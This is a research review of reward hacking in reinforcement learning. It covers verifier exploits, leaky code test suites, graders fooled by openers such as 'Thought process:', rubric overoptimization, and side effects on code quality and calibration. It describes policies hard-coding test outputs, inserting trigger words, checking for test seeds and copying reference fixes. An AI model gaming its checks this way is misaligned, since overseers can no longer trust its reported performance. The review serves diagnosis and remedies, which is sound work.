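Moya and colleagues ask when exploits spread under a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted answers that are exploits, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). When p is 60% and q is 30%, 42% of answers are correct. If p then rises to 65%, correctness falls only if q exceeds about 35%. Reward can therefore rise during a moderate shift toward exploits that hasn't yet reduced correctness.

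Whether q grows depends on the geometry of the policy. Let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_R$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, exploits and rejected answers. Under idealized continuous training, the exploit share grows exactly when

$$(s_E - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_E - s_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The squared term is never negative and increases with q, so it favours exploits more strongly the more common they already are. The other term is positive when a change that favours correct answers over failures also favours exploits over correct answers. For example, learning to read the tests more closely might help a coding policy write proper solutions, but help it even more to hard-code the expected outputs. The term can also be negative, and large enough to stop exploits from spreading. In one simulated task, correctness rose throughout when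 exploits began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the outset when they began as 50%.

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone aren't enough to detect whether a model is exploiting its verifier. Suppose the logs contain every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, but no information about correctness apart from the verdicts. They would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or many were exploits, so an alarm based only on the logs would go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the logs can guarantee fewer exploits without risking correct answers. Reading transcripts can still help, because a reader who understands the task has independent knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, which the logs lack.

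One proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to see whether they are actually correct. The method computes the update that would make the exploits found in the audit (wrong answers that the verifier accepted) less likely, then removes the part of that update that would change the overall acceptance rate, so any probability that exploits lose goes to correct answers.

The researchers tested this on a language model with 500 million parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. The researchers first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and exploits. Inheritance would predict that roughly half of the accepted answers would still be correct after reinforcement learning, but ordinary GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance and 2.2% correctness. Auditing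 every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

Copying the hint worked on every prompt, so this result fits the idea that training amplifies widely shared exploits. The shared exploit probably explains why so few audits were enough, since evidence against one copied hint applies to all the others. A verifier with many unrelated flaws would be harder to correct this way. The formal guarantee assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy can produce, which real audits won't do.

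### Random and systematic errors

Some experiments suggest that verifier errors do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python exercises while randomly reversing test results. When they reversed the results for all answers to a question at once, the average score stayed within 1 point of training with correct results at a 20% error rate, and fell about 2 points below it at 30%. At a 20% error rate, the index J described earlier is 0.6, so the learning signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. Reversing the results for individual answers did more damage, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4% at a 10% error rate.

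Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, and they state that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots, which a policy can exploit. They also note that the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of almost 3 points.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built persistent errors into a verifier for decimal arithmetic. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi give the accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. Policies that learned to include "Certainly" mostly kept their working and added the word at the start. Policies that learned to include "python" wrote what looked like code and made up its output, so training reinforced behaviour that prevented them from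 solving the problem. In the same set-up, moderate random errors only slowed learning.

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculated how far above or below average the true reward was for a policy's answers that contained the trigger. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear. A trigger's frequency and conditional advantage can both be measured before training, but only by someone who already knows which trigger to look for and can tell which answers are correct.

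A verifier's error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed the policy. One verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. The researchers then restricted it to accept only answers on one side. The stricter verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, probably because it trained them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. This is a problem for J, which would rank the stricter verifier higher.

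Wrongly rejecting answers was less harmful. When a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and another fooled the language detector. Both still improved at arithmetic, though more slowly.

Some persistent errors in real tests also seem to do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for short Python exercises with training on more thorough ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. Li and colleagues hypothesize that flaws specific to one exercise spread less easily than a trick that works everywhere, and this would be well worth testing.

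### Flaws in code test suites

Real test suites accept wrong code fairly often, although the published rates depend heavily on who audits them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues, each with a reference fix and tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked an AI attacker to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 of these issues without solving them. The first version of the study reported that 14 of the 49 tasks accepted an incorrect patch, which is the widely cited 28.5% figure. Rajan later found that on three of those 14 tasks, the only passing patches were effectively the correct fix, which lowers the figure to 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

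That figure came from Claude Sonnet 4. When Rajan used the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same tasks, the rate rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Some of these exploits were blatant, such as a patch that set certain security variables only for the file names that appeared in the test.

Still, 57.8% is too high an estimate of how exposed an ordinary policy would be. The attacker saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and without them it succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. A patch can also behave differently from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rate from 57.8% to 21.8%.

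Training data can show which faulty solutions tests have actually rewarded, beyond those an attacker could get past them. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. On inputs described in the issue, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. One patch checked for the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a stored table. In a newer data set, the share judged wrong was 2.3%. No person labelled these cases, and the review was designed to undercount wrong patches.

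In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure. They wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 19.78% of patches that had previously passed and lowered the leading agent's score from 78.80% to 62.20%. But stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required details specific to the reference fix. If other such tests remained, 19.78% is an overestimate. The true rate of rewarded mistakes probably varies widely between environments, so a single figure is not much use to someone choosing an environment.

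### Verifiers that check the wrong property

A verifier can also work as designed and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that explained which ones travelled east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether an answer labelled each train in the example correctly.

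To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and retested the same answer, because a general rule still works after the renaming but a list of names does not. On the hardest 250 tasks, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 184 times and the larger GPT-5 only once. GPT-5 mini never took it at the low reasoning setting, but took it 32 times across all 1,000 tasks at medium and more than 80 times at high. Models that the researchers believed had not been trained with RLVR never took the shortcut.

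The comparison between commercial models can't establish the cause, because their training methods are largely secret. A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained two copies of the Allen Institute for AI's open 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, each with a different checker. With the original checker, reward and performance on the renamed tasks separated after about 250 steps, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With a checker that renamed the objects during training, almost no gap appeared. This supports both the warning and the remedy, but the remedy required knowing that a correct rule doesn't mention particular trains.

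Instruction following has a similar problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. One leading model gave a good explanation without the constraint, but with it, the model answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit.

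The researchers compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints, but language-model judges rated its answers worse. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so this comparison alone can't show that the constraint checker caused the decline in quality. The researchers' own training runs make that explanation more likely. Across five model configurations trained only on constraint checks, the average share of constraints satisfied rose from 27% to 45%, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

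To try to fix this, the researchers first rewarded answers that were likely under the original model, given the request without its constraints. Policies responded with repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The researchers then gave a small bonus only when this likelihood fell within a range set by the original model's own answers, with no bonus above that range. Quality, which the checker had missed, stayed at 4.6, but constraint satisfaction, which it did measure, reached only 35%, losing more than half of its earlier gain.

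### What patching leaves open

Much, but not all, of the work on verifier robustness is engineering that laboratories are likely to do as they find flaws, because flawed rewards waste their computing power. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing verifiers with deceptive outputs before training begins, much as software companies already test their products. Rajan wrote new tests that caught 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set while still accepting the reference fixes. Rajan also cites an automated hardening process that cut an attacker's success rate on another benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

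Some fixes are simple and worth making everywhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that its benchmark now undoes any changes an agent makes to the tests before running them. The benchmark also cut off network access after one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Repairs need to be checked as carefully as the original tests. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those tests rejected the reference fix. In one trial, a model acting as judge reported that seven of eight flawed tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan also reports that the SWE-Bench Pro V2 maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. Afterwards, a simple attack still found exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

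Patching a verifier also requires deciding how strict to make it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 training tasks and found that nearly half (1,091) had tests that rejected some correct patch. The arithmetic experiments suggest that wrongly rejecting answers is usually safer than wrongly accepting them. But if tests reject every correct answer of some kind, the policy has no rewarded examples of that kind to learn from, and if they demand one particular implementation, it learns to guess what the test writer had in mind. How many correct answers a developer should reject to block one exploit depends on how each error affects training, which an audit of the tests alone can't measure.

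Developers who patch verifiers also need a way to decide which flaws to fix first. If Li and colleagues are right, they should start with mistakes that the policy already makes on many tasks and that the verifier accepts on most of those tasks. Li and colleagues describe how to estimate this from a real model's gradients, but their evidence comes from a multiplication table. A useful next experiment would be to predict which known test flaws a coding model's training will amplify, then train the model and check the predictions. The same experiment could compare random audits with audits of the answers most likely to be shared exploits.

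Finally, a patched verifier will face policies more capable than the attacker used to test it. The rate on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled when Rajan changed the attacker but kept the same tests. Developers would like to use the exploits that current models find to estimate how many a future policy could find, but none of these audits provides a way to do that.

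## The case for work on model-based graders

When a lab trains a policy to give medical advice or summarize research, a language model has to grade the outputs in place of a verifier. The reward is then a learned proxy, as with preference reward models, but the scaling laws for those models may not apply to it. Those who would prioritize work on graders argue that reinforcement learning is spreading to these tasks while researchers still understand little about how such rewards fail.

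### From criteria to a score

Suppose someone writes that their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, hit his head an hour ago but feels fine. A rubric for this question might have five criteria:

| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the family to go to an emergency department now | 4 |
| 2 | Explains that warfarin makes bleeding in the skull more likely and that symptoms can take hours to appear | 3 |
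| 3 | Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | 1 |
| 4 | Suggests bringing a list of his medicines | 1 |
| 5 | Recommends aspirin or ibuprofen for pain | −1 |

The negative weight marks something a good response avoids. For each criterion k, the grader returns a verdict $g_k$, which is 1 if the description fits the response and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as

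$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a response sends the father to hospital, mentions the bleeding risk and the list of medicines, and recommends no painkillers, but lists no warning signs and doesn't say that symptoms can be delayed. A strict grader rejects criterion 2 because half of it is missing, so the reward is (4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/10, or 0.6. A lenient grader credits the whole criterion because the response mentions warfarin and bleeding, so the reward is 0.9. With the lenient grader, adding a sentence about delayed symptoms would still earn 0.9, so training would not reward adding it, even though it is the most useful part of the explanation for a man who feels fine.

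### Errors by the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and scientific questions with two graders, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any gap between the grader's score and the panel's came from the grader, not the rubric. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the grader's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. The graders' most common mistake was to credit a compound criterion when the response met only part of it.

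With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The weak grader's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak grader. The panel can err, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

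An audit before training would have given little warning of this. On the untrained policy's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of criteria.

About a third of the 53,447 wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a compound criterion. In other cases the grader inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a response that was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria would help with the first type but not the others.

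Graders can also fail in much cruder ways. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader, which compared each response with a reference answer. The run collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept accepting.

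The researchers then tried such openers, and single punctuation marks, on other models. On one multi-subject question set, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9%, o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. Removing the question from the grader's prompt often reduced these errors, but having the grader reason before its verdict, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably do so.

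Training the grader on counterexamples worked better still. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. On a set of open-ended questions, a 7-billion-parameter grader accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 10.9% of the time when trained without the fragments and 2.0% of the time when trained with them. The grader trained with the fragments still agreed closely with human verdicts on normal answers.

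### Which flaw a policy finds first

A developer can know a grader's flaws without knowing which one the policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts this from two rates that a developer can measure before training: how often the starting policy produces a given pattern, and how often the grader accepts that pattern as correct. Multiplying these rates by the number of responses in a training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewards per step that the policy can expect to collect for the pattern at the start of training.

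Their runs used 256 responses per step. On 61% of problems, one of their graders accepted a bare claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and on 90% it accepted a claim that certain theorems would prove it. Suppose the policy writes the first claim in 2% of its responses and the second in 0.5%. The exposures, or expected acceptances per step, are 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or 3.1, and 256 × 0.005 × 0.90, or 1.2. The policy should exploit the appeal to algorithms first, even though the grader accepts the appeal to theorems on more problems.

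Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The grader's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted this pattern in 6 of those runs, and the policy's own habits alone in 2. In six further runs, designed so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns, exposure was right every time. The grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. Of two related graders, the more accurate one was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three.

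All of this exploitation happened on problems the starting policy rarely solved. An accepted exploit on these problems received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy ones, because of the group averaging described earlier. Blocking exploits one at a time helped little. When the researchers blocked the previously dominant pattern in two runs, a different one became dominant after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

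Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most responses in a group use that exploit, another pattern can become more common only if the grader accepts it more often. Li and colleagues' threshold for shared exploits rises during training for the same reason.

The study's main weakness is that the patterns rarely occurred naturally. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The method also needs a list of patterns to look for, and a policy trained on rubrics is more likely to pick up a stylistic habit than a fixed string.

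*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such habits in a test environment called CHERRL. An ordinary grader scores each response, and a second grader adds a bonus if the response has a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Because the researchers choose the feature, they know what the policy can exploit and can track the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to collect the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

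How soon the policy began exploiting a habit depended on the quality of the early responses that contained it. In health advice, phrases wishing the reader well were about equally common in good and poor early responses, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and exploitation began only at step 460. This fits the exposure account, because a habit that accompanies good answers will become more frequent as the policy improves, but six runs provide only weak support.

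Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. CHERRL lets researchers test detectors against a known starting point, though it doesn't repair anything. An agent that compared early and late responses located that starting point to within 20 steps on average, while monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six cases.

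### What a policy inherits from its grader

Graders also reject correct answers. The arithmetic experiments in the previous section suggested that this mostly slows learning, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports a case where it did lasting harm. Yue and Vance trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Policies trained with lenient graders learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the graders stricter, in one setting until they accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

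Before training, Llama 3.1 8B could correctly name 187 capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, on a list kept out of training. After training with one strict grader, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, but still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. Among the 750 training questions, the model had correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, and the grader had rejected eleven of those answers.

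To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set all twelve by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader about as lenient as an answer key, the policy refused to answer 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when all twelve verdicts were set to accept, and 90% when all twelve were set to reject. The problem would not have shown up in the policy's accuracy or overall abstention rate.

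A grader's mistakes about single answers have little effect on other questions. When a grader rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments showed a similar difference between narrow and widely shared exploits, but here the policy generalizes from wrong rejections.

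Combining graders did not help. With a majority vote of five equally strict graders, the two policies still lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals, because the graders were uncertain about the same answers. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness. Replacing the grader with agreement among sampled answers worked better. Yue and Vance had the untrained policy answer each training question 32 times and, if at least 20 answers agreed, used that answer as the key. On average this did as well as a real answer key, and the policies refused only about a tenth of the capitals. For one policy and dataset, overconfidence left the method 3.4 points short until they required more agreement.

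Counting matching answers works for questions about capital cities but not for essays. The study also leaves open whether blind spots spread the same way when a grader scores long responses against a rubric.

### What the remedies achieve

Some remedies improve the rubric. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors among the best responses matter most. They start from the exact solution for KL-penalized training used in the earlier coding example. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. Training with a perfect grader raises the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.90. If the grader ranks the worse half of responses in reverse order, the average is still 0.898, because the trained policy almost never produces those responses. If the grader reverses the better half instead, the average is 0.60.

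In this argument, a response's score depends only on its true quality. The argument therefore doesn't cover a grader that ranks good answers well but also gives top marks to the word "Solution".

In these experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it over several rounds. In each round, it took the two highest-scoring responses from a pool written by strong models and added criteria that distinguished them. Policies trained on the refined rubrics improved more, and overoptimization began later but still occurred. Because GPT-4.1 also judged which policy's answers were better, the gain on HealthBench is more convincing evidence than those judgments. Even the refined rubrics gave the better of two strong responses a higher score only 47.9% of the time, counting ties as errors.

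Another remedy keeps the rubric the same but changes how training uses it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary rubric training leads to overoptimization. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. Their method ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, leaving out the same criteria for all responses to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time.

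| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Best HealthBench score, 7B policy | 0.293 | 0.316 |
| Refined rubrics (Zhang and colleagues) | HealthBench score, 8B policy | 0.300 | 0.351 |
| Ignoring about half the criteria (Yang and colleagues) | Score late in training, hard HealthBench questions, 8B policy | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Ignoring about half the criteria (Yang and colleagues) | Score late in training, research questions, 8B policy | 50.4% | 57.4% |

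The table doesn't support a ranking of the remedies because the policies and training data differ. Dropout's benefit looks smaller when compared with early stopping. The medical policy's best score was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained almost nothing from dropout. On research questions, dropout raised the best score from 67.5% to 69.8%. If training continued, the score still fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 22 without it. An alternative remedy, giving more weight to criteria on which responses differ most, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

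Knowing when to stop training may therefore help as much as dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They sample responses from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those responses without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The weak graders' scores did not show when to stop, since they were still rising near the end of training.

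### Whether better graders would be enough

The cruder of these problems may fade as graders improve. Lyu and colleagues tested a grader released in 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, that accepted each of their 14 test strings on at most 1.5% of problems, although a related model from the same year accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%. But developers still train with weak graders, partly because of cost. The judge that Yang and colleagues used for evaluation cost about 20 times as much as their grader.

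But a better grader only applies the rubric more faithfully. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare responses from the medical policy trained with their strong grader against those of the untrained model. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The strong grader still helped, since overall quality fell about twice as far with the weak one.

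The researchers blame what the rubrics leave out. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or bury its point. HealthBench's physician-written criteria do somewhat better, but 76.1% of their weight still rewards responses for containing something. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

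*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. In the warfarin example, a response that does everything except send the father to hospital scores 0.6, the same as the strictly graded response that does send him. A policy can therefore make up for missing the crucial decision by adding easy extras. When the researchers edited the untrained model's medical answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

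They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and tested it on physician-written criteria that training had not used. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its ordinary rubric score rose. They grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it. In the warfarin rubric, if criterion 1 were grouped with 5 and criterion 2 with 3, the response that omits the hospital would score 0.5 and the other would stay at 0.6. Grouping raised the trained policy's score to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. Responses 42% shorter scored only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

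The two explanations are compatible, but neither is complete. Changing how the criteria combine recovered less than 40% of the lost score. Group scores are still added together, so padding still raises the total, and the best policy's responses were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Part of the remaining gap may be a real trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of what the ordinary rubrics required. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another approach, which is to repair defects in the rubrics before training begins.

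Comparing responses without a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, is a sensible check on any of these methods, but the result can depend on the judge. On medical questions, both judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on summed criteria, but on scientific questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%.

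## The case for measuring side effects that no grader scores

Medical policies trained on rubrics became more long-winded and less accurate, which Mahmoud and colleagues discovered only because they also asked for judgements that didn't use the rubrics. Any study that compares a proxy reward with a gold reward can likewise detect only the failures that the gold reward measures. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one, and a researcher uses correctness as the gold reward. The gap between the two scores then stays at zero throughout training, even if the policy starts writing code that is hard to maintain or claiming to be certain of answers it has guessed.

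Training can change things that the reward does not measure in at least two ways. First, accepted answers may differ from rejected ones in some other respect. If 40% of a policy's programs are correct, and half of the correct ones are needlessly long compared with a fifth of the wrong ones, then 32% of all its programs are too long. Training that removes only the wrong programs raises this share to 50%, although the verifier never checks length. Second, the effects of updates can carry over to tasks that no verifier scores.

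People who would prioritize side effects want to know what else training changes, even when the reward is correct. So far, researchers have looked mainly at the quality of the model's work, its honesty about what it knows, and its reasons for behaving well.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The results are in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

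The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

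This gap combines two problems. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which no test measures. They rejected others for failing to fix the issue or for breaking something else, and those patches are verifier false positives.

METR also compared different models, not the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't show that training made the code worse. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but this difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the benchmark at release. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

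The best causal evidence on quality still comes from before-and-after comparisons. Yoon and colleagues, for example, found that their policies wrote worse answers after training on constraint checks.

### Calibration and the willingness to abstain

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands. A model that always assigns 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

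The standard verifiable reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to be calibrated. It also gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from a set of paragraphs that sometimes lacked the necessary information. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%), while calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

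Calibration error fell on the training task because the model was right more often, not because it could tell when it was right. After training, both calibration errors equaled the share of wrong answers, 37% and 46%, as they would if the model claimed complete certainty every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure overconfidence by counting only the bands in which confidence exceeds accuracy. In their experiment, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also offer a proof that rewarding correctness alone drives a policy to put all its probability on a single response, but their argument shows only that the reward does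 nothing to preserve variety or doubt. The reward doesn't require a single response, because any mixture of correct responses earns it in full.

Reinforcement learning also makes models worse at abstaining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) made competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting an essential number, and told models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. After ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable problems, none of the four models they tested refused more than 2% of the unanswerable ones.

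The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing them. After this training, three of the models refused between 73% and 90% of unanswerable test problems and most unanswerable factual questions. The fourth, with only 1.5 billion parameters, still refused just 1% of the unanswerable problems. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by a few points or less, but three models lost 7 to 10 points on one competition. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% weren't properly unanswerable, so training may sometimes have rewarded giving up on a solvable problem.

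It is less clear that the verifier is to blame. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions various models left unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left 81. But on questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate and had a lower calibration error (0.317 against 0.496).

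Among models based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version trained to imitate R1's written reasoning left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Imitation was enough to remove nearly all the abstentions, so part of the effect may come from learning to reason at length, or from copying a model that rarely abstains, rather than directly from a correctness reward.

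If the cause is uncertain, at least one remedy is well understood. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer, and changed the reward to

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns at most $p^2$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

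A logarithmic penalty works differently. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct would earn at best −0.31, so the model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which would earn 0.

With the squared penalty, calibration error fell to 0.03 on the training task and 0.21 on the other datasets. Accuracy on the training task was 62.1%, almost the same as without the penalty. Ma and colleagues found that the same reward reduced accuracy more on mathematics. Their own method, which rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration can improve together in both mathematics and code.

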